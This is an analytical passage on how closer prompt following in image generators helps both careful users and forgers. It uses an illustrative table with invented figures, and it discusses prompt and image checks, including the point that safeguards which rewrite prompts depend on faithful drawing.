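### The same skill for different users

A model that reliably draws what a careful user describes will do the same for someone making a fake. Even the ability to exclude things can help a forger, who could ask the model to leave out a label that would show the picture is fake.

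Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image generator receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. A model that follows prompts more closely halves the rate of unrequested harmful content but raises the share of harmful requests it fulfils from 20% to 90%.

| Unrequested harm before the improvement | Unrequested harmful images prevented | Extra harmful images on request | The same, if checks block 90% |
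|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of harmless requests | about 5,000 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.1% of harmless requests | about 500 | 700 | 70 |

Without checks, the better model reduces the total in the first row and increases it in the second. Friedrich and colleagues' result is compatible with either row, because classifier noise could account for most of the 1%. With checks, the better model reduces the total in both rows. But the assumption that it would halve unrequested harm is generous, because progress on ordinary prompts seems to help little with exclusions.

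Every harmful image also counts equally in the totals. Someone who gets an unwanted suggestive picture can usually delete it, although a child may already have seen it. But people who request a sexual image of a colleague or a false news photograph generally mean to use it against someone else, so a few hundred of these images could easily do more damage than several thousand unwanted ones.

Developers can keep much of the benefit of closer prompt following for harmless users if they block harmful requests separately, as OpenAI does by checking prompts and images. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT Images 2.5 for new risks from more capable models.

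Some of these safeguards depend on faithfulness. When ChatGPT turns a request for a fake government memo into a request for a cartoon, the change protects people only if the image model draws a cartoon. Whether faithfulness prevents harm therefore depends largely on who writes the final prompt. In a hosted product, the developer's language model often writes it, but someone running an open model on their own computer writes it themselves and can also switch off any checks.
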